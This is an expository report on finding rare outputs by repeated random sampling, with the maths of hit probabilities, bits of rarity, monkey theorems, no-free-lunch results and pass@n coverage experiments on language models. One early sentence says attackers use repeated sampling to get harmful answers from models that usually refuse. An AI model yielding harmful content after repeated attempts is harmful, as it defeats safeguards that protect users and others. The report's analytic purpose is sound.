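# Finding rare behaviour in very large output spaces by random sampling, evolutionary search and gradients

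## What does it mean to search by sampling?

Searching by sampling means drawing outputs at random from a source, checking each one, and stopping when one has the property the searcher wants. The source can be as simple as a program that strings random letters together, or as complex as a language model, a program trained on text that writes by choosing one small piece of text after another. The searcher needs a source that can produce the wanted output and a way to recognise it, but doesn't need to know where it lies among the possible outputs.

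Researchers use repeated sampling to get correct solutions to hard mathematics and programming problems from models that usually fail at them. Attackers use it to get harmful answers from models that usually refuse. Rare behaviour can also appear when nobody is searching for it. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, note that some AI systems handle billions of interactions a day, so a behaviour that never appeared in testing may well appear in use. In each case, the outcome depends mostly on the probability that a single sample produces the behaviour.

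### Outputs, targets and checkers

The *output space* of a system is the set of all outputs it could produce. Language models write in tokens, each a word or part of a word, so the output space of a model that writes exactly 20 tokens is the set of all possible 20-token sequences. The small models studied in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, which allows about 5 × 10^93 sequences of this length, nearly all of them gibberish.

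The *target set* consists of all outputs that show the specified behaviour. In our running example, these are English sentences of 20 tokens that never use the letter e. If each word and the full stop count as one token, one member is "A small dog ran across our lawn and hid among tall stalks of corn until it saw us go." A search can look for any member of the set rather than one particular string.

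A *checker* is any procedure that decides whether an output belongs to the target set. Wu and Hilton write it as a function that returns 1 if the output has the property and 0 otherwise. In the running example, one line of code can scan for the letter e, but deciding whether a string is an English sentence is harder and takes a human reader or a program good enough to replace one.

The *hit probability*, p, is the chance that one draw lands in the target set. It is the sum of the probabilities of all the set's members, so it depends on both the source and the target. A random typist and a trained model can share an output space but have very different hit probabilities for the same target. For the arithmetic below, suppose a source writes an e-free sentence once in a million draws, which is an invented figure.

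### From one draw to many

If one draw succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. When the draws are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one hit is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − p)^n

For small p, (1 − p)^n is very close to e^(−np), where e is the constant 2.718. The result then depends only on the product np, the average number of hits that n draws would give. With p at one in a million:

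| Number of draws | Chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 693,000 | 50% |
| 1,000,000 (1/p) | 63% |
| 3,000,000 (3/p) | 95% |
| 4,600,000 | 99% |

The approximation is good even when p is not tiny. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) plots the formula for p = 0.04, where 1/p is 25 draws. The exact chance of at least one success is 64% after 25 draws and 95% after 75.

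If each draw has probability p of a hit, the first hit takes 1/p draws on average. To see why, call this average W. The searcher always makes one draw, and with probability 1 − p it fails and the average wait from there is still W, so W = 1 + (1 − p)W, which gives W = 1/p. If p really is one in a million, 37% of searches will still have found nothing after a million draws, and those searches will still face an average wait of another million.

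All of this assumes that the draws are independent and that p stays fixed. Kazdan and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and list some methods it excludes: a model that reflects on its earlier answers, a program that repairs code after it fails, and an attacker who rewrites the prompt after each refusal. This report uses the term *unguided sampling* for independent draws from one fixed distribution.

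The formula also needs the p of one particular target. An average over several targets gives the wrong answer, because with many draws the rarest targets determine the result. *Planning In Natural Language* gives an example with two sets of three problems. In the first set, the hit probabilities are 0.001, 0.7 and 0.9, which average 53% on the first try. In the second, they are 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25, which average 13%. After 100 draws per problem, the second set is almost completely solved, while the first has reached only about 70% because the problem at 0.001 is still unlikely to be solved.

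### Bits of rarity

Probabilities this small are easier to compare on a logarithmic scale. The *bits of rarity* of a target are minus the base-2 logarithm of its hit probability. A target with a hit probability of one in two has 1 bit, one in 1,024 is 10 bits, and one in a million is about 20 bits. Multiplying probabilities adds their bits, so if one e-free sentence in eight is a question, an e-free question has 3 more bits than an e-free sentence, or about 23 in all.

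The idea has appeared before in writing about intelligence. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) proposed measuring how strongly a process steers towards preferred outcomes by counting the outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, dividing by the number of all possible outcomes, and expressing that fraction in bits. The measure is relative to the random selection that would have happened otherwise. A later forum post, *How to measure optimisation power*, objects that the number reflects how hard a solution would be to come up with, not how good it is. That is a fair objection to a measure of intelligence, but it doesn't matter here because we want to measure how hard an output is to find.

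If each draw has probability p of hitting the target, the chance of at least one hit in n draws is at most np. Taking n draws therefore raises the hit probability by at most a factor of n, or log2(n) bits. A thousand draws gain about 10 bits, a million about 20, and a billion about 30. A target with b bits of rarity needs around 2^b draws, and each further bit doubles that number. With a million draws, the chance of hitting a 30-bit target is about one in a thousand.

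Wu and Hilton studied how often random inputs would make a small model choose a particular token, for tokens whose probabilities lay between one in 100,000 (16.6 bits) and one in a billion (29.9 bits). To establish the true values, they ran the models on 2^32 random inputs (about 4.3 billion, or 32 bits), in which the rarest of these events should occur about four times. They then gave each estimation method a budget of 2^16 model calls (16 bits), which they deliberately set just too low for plain sampling to find any of these events.

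*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves a related limit for best-of-n sampling, in which a program draws n outputs, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. The usual measure of how much this selection changes the distribution of outputs is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the average, over the selected outputs, of the logarithm of how many times likelier selection has made each one. This divergence is at most log(n) − (n − 1)/n in natural logarithms. For n = 1,000 the limit is about 8.5 bits, slightly less than log2(1,000), which is about 10 bits.

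A source with two equally likely outputs shows that this expression is not always exact, though earlier papers treated it as such. Keeping the best of n draws can shift that source's distribution by at most one bit, however large n is, because the better output already had a probability of one half.

### How a language model draws a sentence

A language model samples from the output space one token at a time. From the prompt and the text so far, it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The program picks one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats.

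The probability of a whole sentence is therefore the product of its tokens' probabilities, and its rarity in bits is the sum of theirs. If each of the 20 tokens had a one-in-four chance given the tokens before it, that exact sentence would have 40 bits of rarity. The target set can be far less rare than any of its members because it has so many of them.

*Temperature* is a setting, T, that divides all the scores before the softmax. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities of 90% and 10%, a ratio of 9 to 1. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 the ratio is squared, to 81 to 1, which leaves the unlikely token with a probability of about 1%. At T = 2 the ratio shrinks to 3 to 1. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) explains that as T approaches 0, the program always picks the top-scoring token. A thousand draws then all give the same sentence, so p is either 0 or 1.

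*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) shows that a higher temperature does not always make whole outputs more varied. This is because temperature acts on one token at a time. For example, a model's first token might usually be A, followed by any of a thousand equally likely continuations, and occasionally B, followed by the only possible continuation. Raising the temperature makes the model choose B more often, so the outputs as a whole become less varied.

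Some evidence suggests that the best temperature for finding a rare success differs from problem to problem. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, tested small Qwen3 models on AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition for school students. On one problem, 1,024 draws produced 2 correct solutions at T = 0.7 and none at T = 0.9. This is weak evidence by itself, because if the chance of a correct solution were 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, 1,024 draws would still produce none 13.5% of the time.

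Their comparison at roughly equal compute is more persuasive. With one of the models, going from 1,024 to 13,312 draws at a single temperature solved no further problems, after a check of the reasoning excluded lucky guesses. Spreading the draws over temperatures from 0 to 1.2 raised the share of problems solved by 6.67 percentage points. That is only two more problems in a competition of 30, so the size of the effect remains uncertain. But changing the temperature does change the distribution, and therefore p.

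### Producing, recognising and estimating

"Finding" a rare behaviour can mean any of three tasks, and success at one does not guarantee success at the others.

*Producing* a rare output means getting the source to emit at least one member of the target set. *Recognising* it means running a checker that picks that member out from the failures. A random typist may produce an e-free sentence that nobody notices among the gibberish, and a reader who would spot one immediately may be unable to write one.

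*Estimating* means putting a number on p. A single example proves that p is above zero but gives little idea of its size, especially if it was found by a method that favours such examples. Plain counting works when p is well above 1/n. When p is much smaller, the count is almost always zero, and, as Wu and Hilton point out, you can't tell a probability of 10^−10 from one of 10^−20 from a count of zero. A tester with a million draws would almost certainly see neither behaviour, but in a system with a billion interactions a day, the first would probably occur within weeks and the second would not be expected in a hundred million years. Some of Wu and Hilton's methods estimate p without producing the rare output, by fitting a probability distribution to a model's internal values on ordinary inputs and extrapolating into its tail.

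What a searcher can learn from a failure matters most when the task is producing. A checker that returns only 0 or 1 gives every failure the same score. *Partial credit* is a score that rises as failed outputs get closer to the target. In the running example, it could be the share of tokens without the letter e. With "little" in place of "small", the sentence about the dog gets 0 from the checker but 19 out of 20 in partial credit.

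Unguided sampling draws every candidate from the same distribution, so a failed draw has no effect on the next one. Evolutionary search repeatedly varies the best candidates so far, so it uses the ranking of failures. For example, a sentence with one offending token ranks above a sentence with four and becomes the starting point for new variants. Gradient methods calculate, for each adjustable number in the system, how fast the score would rise or fall if that number changed slightly, which gives a direction for the next change.

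## How far can blind chance get?

The least informed source gives every output the same probability. Its hit probability is the number of outputs in the target set divided by the number in the output space. The usual illustration is a monkey at a typewriter.

### The infinite monkey theorem

Suppose a monkey presses keys for ever, and each press is equally likely to hit any key, regardless of earlier presses. The infinite monkey theorem is the claim that the monkey will almost surely type any given finite text, including *Hamlet*. The French mathematician Émile Borel used the image in a 1913 article on statistical mechanics.

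The proof divides the stream of keystrokes into blocks as long as the target text. On a keyboard with K keys, a block matches a target of L characters with probability q = 1/K^L, which is tiny but above zero. The blocks are independent, so the chance that none of the first n matches is (1 − q)^n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. The chance that no block ever matches can't be larger than any of these numbers, so it is zero.

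"Almost surely" means with probability 1, which is slightly weaker than "necessarily". The monkey could type the letter G for ever and never produce *Hamlet*, but the total probability of all such exceptions is zero.

The proof uses only the fact that q is greater than zero, so its conclusion holds whether q is one half or one in 10^100. The average wait, however, is two blocks in the first case and 10^100 in the second. With enough keystrokes, any given text becomes likely to appear. But a real searcher has a fixed number of keystrokes, and however large that number is, some texts are too long to have a realistic chance of appearing.

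The proof also needs q to stay the same from block to block. If the chance of success were 1/4 on the first attempt and halved on each later one, the chance of ever succeeding would be at most 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + …, or one half, even with infinitely many attempts. *Infinity in computable probability* (2011) proves that an infinite troop of monkeys with different typing habits can be almost certain to succeed while the chance for a finite group is as small as one likes. For example, if the first billion monkeys type only the letter s and the rest type at random, the troop is still almost certain to produce *Hamlet*, but none of the first billion monkeys can type it.

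### Finite monkeys

By one count, *Hamlet* has 199,749 characters, including spaces and punctuation. With 64 equally likely symbols (capital and small letters plus 12 others), each character takes 6 bits and the whole play takes about 1.2 million. The chance of typing it correctly at random on the first try is about one in 10^360,783. Counting only the play's 130,000 or so letters and using a 26-key keyboard roughly halves the exponent, which makes no practical difference.

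In *A numerical evaluation of the Finite Monkeys Theorem*, Woodcock and Falletta (2024) calculated what a large but finite number of monkeys could type in a finite time. They assumed that each chimpanzee presses one key per second, day and night, on a 30-key keyboard for a working life of 10^9 seconds, a little over 30 years. About 200,000 chimpanzees are alive today, and they held that number constant until the heat death of the universe, which they assumed to be 10^100 years from now.

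The target may appear anywhere in the stream, so almost every keystroke completes a new candidate. If M monkeys each press N keys, the chance that none types the target is about e^(−MN/K^L). This is the same formula as for unguided sampling, with MN as the number of draws.

| Text | Average keystrokes needed | Chance in one chimpanzee's life | Chance before the heat death |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bananas" | 2.2 × 10^10 | 5% | almost 1 |
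| "I chimp, therefore I am" | 9.4 × 10^33 | 10^−25 | almost 1 |
| *Curious George* (about 1,800 words) | 10^15,155 | 10^−15,146 | 6.4 × 10^−15,043 |
| Shakespeare's complete works | 10^7,448,366 | 10^−7,448,357 | 6.4 × 10^−7,448,254 |

These results are easy to explain in bits. One chimpanzee makes about 2^30 keystrokes in its working life, which is 30 bits. Employing 200,000 chimpanzees at once adds fewer than 18 bits, and continuing to the end of the universe adds 327, for a total of about 375. Each character on this keyboard requires 4.9 bits, so the chimpanzees would be expected to produce one copy of any given text of about 76 characters. Shakespeare's works would require nearly 25 million bits.

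The chance of success falls sharply as the text gets longer. Under the same assumptions, a given text of 70 characters is almost certain to appear before the heat death, while one of 80 characters has a chance of about one in 230,000. Typing a thousand times faster would add only 10 bits, or two characters, to the length within reach.

The same formula gives the infinite monkey theorem when the number of keystrokes grows without limit and Woodcock and Falletta's result when it stops at 6.4 × 10^112. They therefore overstate the conflict when they call the theorem misleading and write that their evaluation "effectively contradicts" a famous piece of folk mathematics.

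### Twenty tokens and the limits of physics

The same arithmetic applies to language models, which have many more tokens than a keyboard has keys. Rounding the vocabulary of the small models mentioned earlier up to 50,000 tokens gives about 10^94 possible sequences of 20 tokens. If all tokens are equally likely, each one adds 15.6 bits of rarity, so a particular sequence has 312 bits.

Physics limits how fast any computer can work through the possible outputs. Under the Margolus–Levitin theorem, as restated in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025), a system with energy E can perform at most 2Et/πħ logical operations in time t, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the physicist Seth Lloyd applied this limit to a one-kilogram computer that turns its entire mass into usable energy, and found a maximum of 5.4 × 10^50 operations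 per second.

Suppose this computer could generate and check a sequence in a single operation, though it would really need far more. Going through all the 20-token sequences would still take about 6 × 10^35 years, compared with the universe's age of about 1.4 × 10^10 years.

The largest conceivable computer is the universe itself. Lloyd calculated in *Computational capacity of the universe* that it can have performed no more than 10^120 operations since it began, or about 399 bits' worth. A universe that had done nothing else could have listed every sequence of 20 tokens (312 bits), or even of 25, but not of 26 (406 bits).

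Actual computers fall far short of this. *Hempel's dilemma and the physics of computation*, from 2007, estimated that all man-made computers had performed about 10^30 operations in total. That is about 100 bits, enough to try every six-token sequence if each took one operation. The total has grown a great deal since then, but even a billionfold increase would add only 30 bits, or just under two tokens.

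### The fraction matters, not the size of the space

These figures are for one exact sequence, but a huge output space is no obstacle if the target set is huge too.

Suppose that half the tokens in the vocabulary contain no letter e. (This figure and those in the next paragraph are invented.) A blind draw of 20 tokens then avoids the letter with probability 1/2^20, or about one in a million, which is 20 bits of rarity. Around 10^88 of the 10^94 possible outputs qualify, so a laptop could find one quickly.

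Nearly all these finds would be gibberish. The running example also requires an English sentence, which is much harder to hit by chance. If about 100 tokens at each position could continue an acceptable sentence, there would be 100^20, or 10^40, e-free sentences, but they would make up only one in 10^54 of the output space. That is 179 bits of rarity, far too many for blind sampling.

Rarity grows with output length only if the target restricts the added tokens. If the only requirement is that the first token be "dog", the rarity is 15.6 bits whether the output has 20 tokens or 20,000.

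*Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Igel and Toussaint, 2003) gives an exact formula for the average number of tests needed to find an acceptable candidate. If a space has |X| members, n of which are acceptable, a search that never repeats a test needs (|X| + 1)/(n + 1) tests, averaged over all possible placements of the acceptable members. Blind sampling with repeats needs |X|/n on average. Avoiding repeats halves the number of tests when there is a single target, but saves only about 9% with ten targets and a negligible amount with 10^40.

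### Can any method do better on a needle?

A *needle function* scores a single target 1 and everything else 0. A password check, for example, accepts the right password and rejects all others without revealing how close a wrong guess was.

Computer scientists study such problems in the *black-box* setting, where the searcher can learn about the function only by submitting candidates and seeing their scores. They measure a method by the number of evaluations it makes and ignore any computation in between. *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (Doerr, 2018) presents a theorem by Droste, Jansen and Wegener that if the needle could be anywhere in a space S, even the best possible method needs (|S| + 1)/2 evaluations on average in the worst case.

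To see why, put the needle in a random position and consider a method that makes no random choices. Every answer it receives before it succeeds is 0, so it has nothing to react to and is effectively working through a list fixed in advance. If the list has no repeats, the needle is equally likely to be at any place on it, and the average number of tries is (|S| + 1)/2. Repeating candidates only increases this. A randomised method picks one of these lists by chance, so its average can't be lower either. The worst position takes at least as many tries on average as a random one, so it also takes at least (|S| + 1)/2.

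Testing candidates in random order without repeats achieves exactly this figure. Blind sampling with repeats takes |S| evaluations on average, which is within a factor of two, or one bit, of the best possible method. For one particular sequence of 20 tokens, the best possible black-box search would reduce 312 bits to 311.

For strings of n bits, the formula gives 2^(n−1) + 0.5 evaluations. Wang, Zheng and Doerr (2021) point out in *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* that this rules out a fast solution by any hill-climbing or evolutionary algorithm.

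Blind search for a single target sequence is hard because each failed guess eliminates only itself. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, and it carries that much only if the two answers are equally likely. If every question could split the remaining candidates in half, 312 questions would be enough to identify one sequence among 10^94.

If the score instead counts how many bits of a hidden string the guess has right, the searcher can flip one bit at a time and keep each flip that raises the score. Doerr gives a limit of n + 1 evaluations for a string of n bits, so a 312-bit string takes at most 313. The output space is as large as before, and there is still only one target.

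The needle bound has two important conditions. The first is that the searcher knows nothing about where the needle is. Doerr shows that if the searcher knows the needle lies in a smaller set, the size of that set replaces |S| in the formula, and if the searcher knows exactly where it is, one evaluation is enough. For example, a burglar who knows that a four-digit code is the owner's birthday has at most 366 codes to try instead of 10,000.

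The searcher must also be unable to look inside the checker. Anyone who can read the rule "no letter e" can write a suitable sentence without testing millions of random strings. A problem can also need few evaluations in the black-box setting and still be hard in practice. An example in Doerr is finding the largest group of mutually connected points in a network. A black-box method can ask about every possible connection, one at a time, and then work out the answer offline. For n points this takes at most n(n − 1)/2 + 1 evaluations, but nobody knows a fast way to do the offline calculation.

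### No free lunch

The needle result is a special case of the *no free lunch* theorem for search, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. People often shorten the theorem to "no search method is better than any other", which leaves out its conditions.

Suppose two black-box algorithms, neither of which tests the same candidate twice, run for the same number of evaluations on every possible function from a finite set of candidates to a finite set of scores, with each function counted once. Performance can be measured in any way that depends only on the sequence of scores an algorithm has seen. Igel and Toussaint give the conclusion in its strict form, which is that every level of performance occurs on exactly as many functions for one algorithm as for the other, so their average performance is also equal.

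Suppose there are four candidates, each scoring 0 or 1, so that 16 functions are possible. If the first candidate tested scores 0, eight functions remain. For each untested candidate, four of these assign a 1 and four a 0. The first score therefore gives no information about the others, and no choice of what to test next is better than any other. The same holds after every later test.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, illustrates how strange this average is. Suppose two algorithms are searching for low scores, and one always moves downhill while the other moves uphill. Over all functions, the total margin by which the uphill algorithm wins equals the total margin by which it loses.

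The usual reply is that real problems are not drawn evenly from all possible functions. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) describes the set of all functions as enormous and full of "unnatural" ones that would never arise in practice. A rough count supports this. There are 2^(10^94) possible yes-or-no checkers for sequences of 20 tokens, but programs of up to a million bits can express fewer than 2^1,000,001 of them, so almost every function in the average is one that nobody could write down.

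That argument is not enough by itself, because a password check takes only a few lines of code and is still a needle function. Igel and Toussaint describe a sharpened theorem that covers smaller collections of functions, each equally likely. All algorithms perform equally on a collection if and only if it is *closed under permutation*, meaning that shuffling the scores among the candidates in any way always gives another function in the collection. The collection of all needle functions is closed under permutation, because shuffling the scores only moves the needle.

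Few collections of functions are closed under permutation. With four candidates and two possible scores, there are 65,535 non-empty collections, and the formula in Igel and Toussaint gives only 31 that are closed. The share falls extremely fast as the space grows. However, this count is weak evidence about real problems, because nobody chooses a collection of problems at random.

Their argument from structure is better. In many real problems, similar candidates have similar scores. If neighbouring candidates never differ by the full range of scores, the collection can't be closed under permutation, because some shuffle would put the best score next to the worst. Partial credit in the running example has this property, because changing one token changes the share of e-free tokens by at most one twentieth. The score of one sentence is therefore informative about the scores of its neighbours,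 and an algorithm can use this to beat blind chance.

Whether an algorithm beats random sampling depends on how well it matches the distribution of problems. Wolpert is right that an uneven distribution is not enough to justify a favourite method, because an algorithm that does well on some distributions must do correspondingly badly on others. On the partial-credit score, for example, a method that keeps the worst sentences would do worse than random sampling.

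The same trade-off applies to a source that favours some outputs over others. Its probabilities must add up to 1, so any probability it adds to English sentences must come from the rest of the output space. A source that favours English gives most strings of gibberish a lower probability than the monkey does.

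## How much does a trained language model improve the odds?

Training moves probability away from gibberish and towards text that resembles the training data. A blind source gives all 50,000 tokens the same probability, so each token carries 15.6 bits. A trained model computes new probabilities at every position, and in ordinary prose it usually assigns most of the probability to a few plausible continuations.

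Suppose, as an invented example, that the model gives each token of an acceptable sentence a probability of one in eight, or 3 bits. A 20-token sentence then has 60 bits of rarity instead of 312, so training has multiplied its probability by 2^252, or about 7 × 10^75. The total would also be 60 bits if nineteen tokens had 2 bits each and one had 22, so a single surprising token can account for more than a third of the rarity.

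A model's *log loss* is the average number of bits per token it assigns to human text. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) treats log loss as a measure of how much human writing the model covers, because a model can get a low log loss only by giving reasonable probability to nearly everything in the reference text. The log loss on ordinary prose is probably too optimistic for our running example, because a model that has learned English gives high probability to "the" in many places where a sentence without the letter e needs another word.

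A large target set reduces the rarity further. Suppose the target is any 20-token sentence without the letter e that tells the same story about the dog, and that there are a million acceptable wordings, each with a rarity of 60 bits under the model. Their probabilities add up to 10^6/2^60, which is about 40 bits of rarity. A million wordings would also reduce the rarity under the blind source by 20 bits, but only to 292 bits.

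This saving is limited because the probabilities must add up to 1. At most 2^60 sequences, or about 10^18, can each have a probability of at least one in 2^60. Nearly all of the 10^40 e-free sentences in the earlier estimate must therefore be rarer than that, even for a model that writes only e-free sentences.

### What a large laboratory can draw

Google's *I/O 2026* (2026), a statement from its May developer conference, reports a total of more than 3.2 quadrillion (3.2 × 10^15) tokens a month across the company's products. If Google used all of them for 20-token draws, it could make 1.6 × 10^14 draws a month, which is about 2^47, or 47 bits.

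| Source and target | Bits of rarity | Average hits per month | Average wait for a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind source, one exact sentence | 312 | 2 × 10^−80 | 5 × 10^78 years |
| Trained model, one exact sentence | 60 | 0.00014 | 600 years |
| Trained model, any of a million wordings | 40 | 140 | 5 hours |

This budget is probably too large, because tokens "processed" would normally include the prompts that models read as well as the text they write. If only a tenth of the tokens were output, the budget would shrink by 3.3 bits.

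A newer figure covers only the part of Google's traffic that passes through its model APIs, which let other companies' software use the models. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports that in October Alphabet, Google's parent company, put this traffic at nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, or about 1.4 quadrillion a month. In May the APIs were handling 19 billion a minute, so even if all of Google's traffic had grown at the same rate since then, the budget would have gained less than one bit.

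Google's monthly total grew about 330-fold in the two years before the May statement, from 9.7 trillion tokens. That increase is equivalent to 8.4 bits, enough to extend an exact sentence by fewer than three tokens at 3 bits each.

### Coverage in repeated-sampling experiments

On real tasks nobody knows the hit probabilities in advance, so researchers measure *coverage* (also written pass@n), the share of problems on which at least one of n draws succeeds. This requires a checker that can recognise a successful draw, which is a separate difficulty.

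The best-known experiments are by Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, a title that alludes to the infinite monkey theorem. They gave two Llama 3 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), 10,000 independent tries at every problem in four collections:

- 128 school-level word problems from GSM8K
- 128 harder competition problems from MATH
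- 130 problems from MiniF2F-MATH, which require a formal proof
- programming problems from CodeContests

The fifth collection was SWE-bench Lite, which asks a model to fix real faults in software projects. There they used a DeepSeek model and limited it to 250 tries per problem to save money. They also tested smaller and older models on MATH and CodeContests. Some of their results:

| Model | Task | Fewer draws | More draws |
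|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% (1 draw) | 56% (250) |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | MATH | 82.9% (100) | 98.44% (10,000) |
| Pythia-160M | MATH | 0.27% (1) | 57% (10,000) |
| Gemma-2B | CodeContests | 0.02% (1) | 7.1% (10,000) |
| All eight Pythia models | CodeContests | 0% (1) | 0% (10,000) |

A single set of 10,000 draws per problem is enough to estimate coverage for every smaller n. If C of a problem's draws are correct, the chance that n draws all fail is the number of ways to pick n from the 10,000 − C failures, divided by the number of ways to pick n from all 10,000. Coverage at n is one minus that chance, averaged over the problems.

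The success rates are now out of date, but the comparisons are still useful. OpenAI's GPT-4o beat the two Llama models and the DeepSeek model on every task when each had one try, but all three overtook GPT-4o's single try when given enough tries. Using several tries could also be cheaper. Five tries by the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80, while one try by GPT-4o solved 24% for $39.

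Brown and colleagues also found that the coverage curves of models from the same family have nearly the same shape. With the number of draws on a logarithmic axis, the curves differ mainly by a horizontal shift. Moving to a better model in the family therefore divides the number of draws needed by roughly the same factor at every level of coverage, which saves roughly the same number of bits.

Some of the coverage may come from lucky guesses, because the grader for GSM8K and MATH checks only the final answer. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) argues that when a task has few possible answers, coverage at large n does not separate ability from chance. For example, a program that guesses at random among 1,000 answers has a 99.995% chance of finding the right one at least once in 10,000 tries.

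Brown and colleagues read 105 GSM8K solutions in which the smaller Llama had reached the expected answer, and found sound reasoning in over 90% of them. Most of that model's successes were therefore probably not guesses. But Pythia-160M is 50 times smaller, and lucky guesses may account for much of its 57% on MATH. The Pythia models solved no CodeContests problems, which fits this explanation because a working program is much harder to guess than a number. Brown and colleagues suggest another reason, that Pythia's training data contained less code, and both may be true.

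In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) also took up to 10,000 draws per problem, on 128 problems each from GSM8K and MATH. They used Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, saved at several stages of training, so they could compare the effect of more training with that of more draws. On GSM8K, they described minus the logarithm of coverage as a constant plus a term that shrinks as a power of the computation used in training.

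With one draw, the constant was about 2, so coverage would level off far below 100% however long the training. From about 100 draws onwards, the constant was nearly zero. The exponent also rose, from 0.12 with one draw to 0.375 with 10,000. Ten times as much training computation therefore divides the shrinking term by 1.3 with one draw and by 2.4 with 10,000. This suggests that extra training can make hard problems much easier to solve by repeated sampling, even when first-try success is close to levelling off. However, the constant comes from extrapolating a fitted curve, and all the data come from one old family of models.

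More recent work supports the assumption that each problem has a fixed hit probability. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) analysed published logs in which a small Llama model answered 500 MATH problems 256 times each, in five separate sessions. Coverage reached 88% after 256 draws. Each problem's success rate varied between sessions hardly more than chance would produce. The estimated correlation due to this extra variation was 0.0007 on a scale from 0 to 1.

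### Why coverage rises so slowly across a benchmark

If each draw solves a problem with probability p, the chance that n draws all miss is (1 − p)^n, which falls exponentially with n. But across a whole benchmark, Brown and colleagues found that the negative logarithm of coverage (the share of problems solved at least once) falls roughly as a power law, so each doubling of the number of draws divides it by about the same factor. When coverage is high, this quantity nearly equals the share of problems missed. At 95% coverage, for example, it is 0.051 and the share missed is 0.05.

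Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain how both patterns can hold. They plotted the Pythia results separately for each of 128 MATH problems. Each curve fell exponentially, while the average followed a power law. The average behaves differently because hit probabilities vary between problems. A few draws solve the easy problems, and after that the average depends on harder and harder ones.

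The *Beta distribution* is a convenient model of this spread. It gives the hit probability p a density proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1), where a and b are positive constants. If a is below 1, the density rises without limit as p approaches zero, so the benchmark has many very hard problems.

The share of problems still unsolved after n draws is the average of (1 − p)^n over this distribution. Multiplying the density by (1 − p)^n only changes the exponent of (1 − p) from b − 1 to b + n − 1. The average is therefore

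B(a, b + n) / B(a, b)

where B(a, b) is the area under p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1) between 0 and 1. For large n, Bay and Yearick use Stirling's approximation to simplify this to

[Γ(a + b) / Γ(b)] × n^(−a)

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to numbers that aren't whole. The part in square brackets doesn't depend on n, so the misses fall as n^(−a).

A rougher argument gives the same exponent. After n draws, the model has solved almost all problems with p well above 1/n and almost none with p well below it, so the unsolved share is close to the share of problems with p below 1/n. Near zero, the density of p is roughly proportional to p^(a−1), and the area under that curve from 0 to 1/n is proportional to (1/n)^a.

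Suppose a = 0.3 and b = 1. The average success rate is then a/(a + b), or 23%. To halve the misses, the searcher needs 2^(1/0.3), or about 10, times as many draws. The table compares this benchmark with one where every problem has the same 23% success rate.

| Draws per problem | Missed, all problems equally hard | Missed, Beta distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 44.1% |
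| 100 | practically 0 | 22.5% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 11.3% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 5.7% |
| 100,000 | practically 0 | 2.8% |

Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the misses follow a power law with exponent a whenever the density of p near zero behaves like p^(a−1), even if the full distribution is not a Beta. Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. If p is spread evenly between zero and some maximum, a is 1, and doubling the draws halves the misses. If no problem has a p below some fixed minimum, the misses eventually fall exponentially.

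The power law therefore describes a collection of problems. It doesn't apply to a search for one behaviour with a single hit probability p, which still takes around 1/p draws. Other collections may not follow it. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that benchmarks may follow the power law because their designers deliberately include a range of difficulties, and because researchers are more likely to report a striking pattern.

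### Why the average success rate overstates coverage

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^n always gives too high a result for more than one draw if p is an average over several problems and some are harder than others. Bay and Yearick prove this from the fact that (1 − p)^n, the chance of missing on all n draws, curves upwards as a function of p. On such a curve, the average height of two points is greater than the height halfway between them, so the average chance of missing is greater than the chance of missing at the average p.

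If one problem has a hit probability of 50% and another has zero, the average is 25%, for which the formula gives 94% coverage after ten draws. The true coverage is just under 50%, because the second problem never gets solved. *Beyond Pass@k* shows two models with the same first-try success rate of 50%, but coverage rises with more draws for only one of them. Coverage stays flat if a model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest.

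The error can be large. Gemma-2B's average success rate on CodeContests was 0.02%, which would give 86% coverage after 10,000 draws if all the problems were equally hard, but Brown and colleagues measured 7.1%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that first-try success and coverage at 256 draws can move in opposite directions after reinforcement learning.

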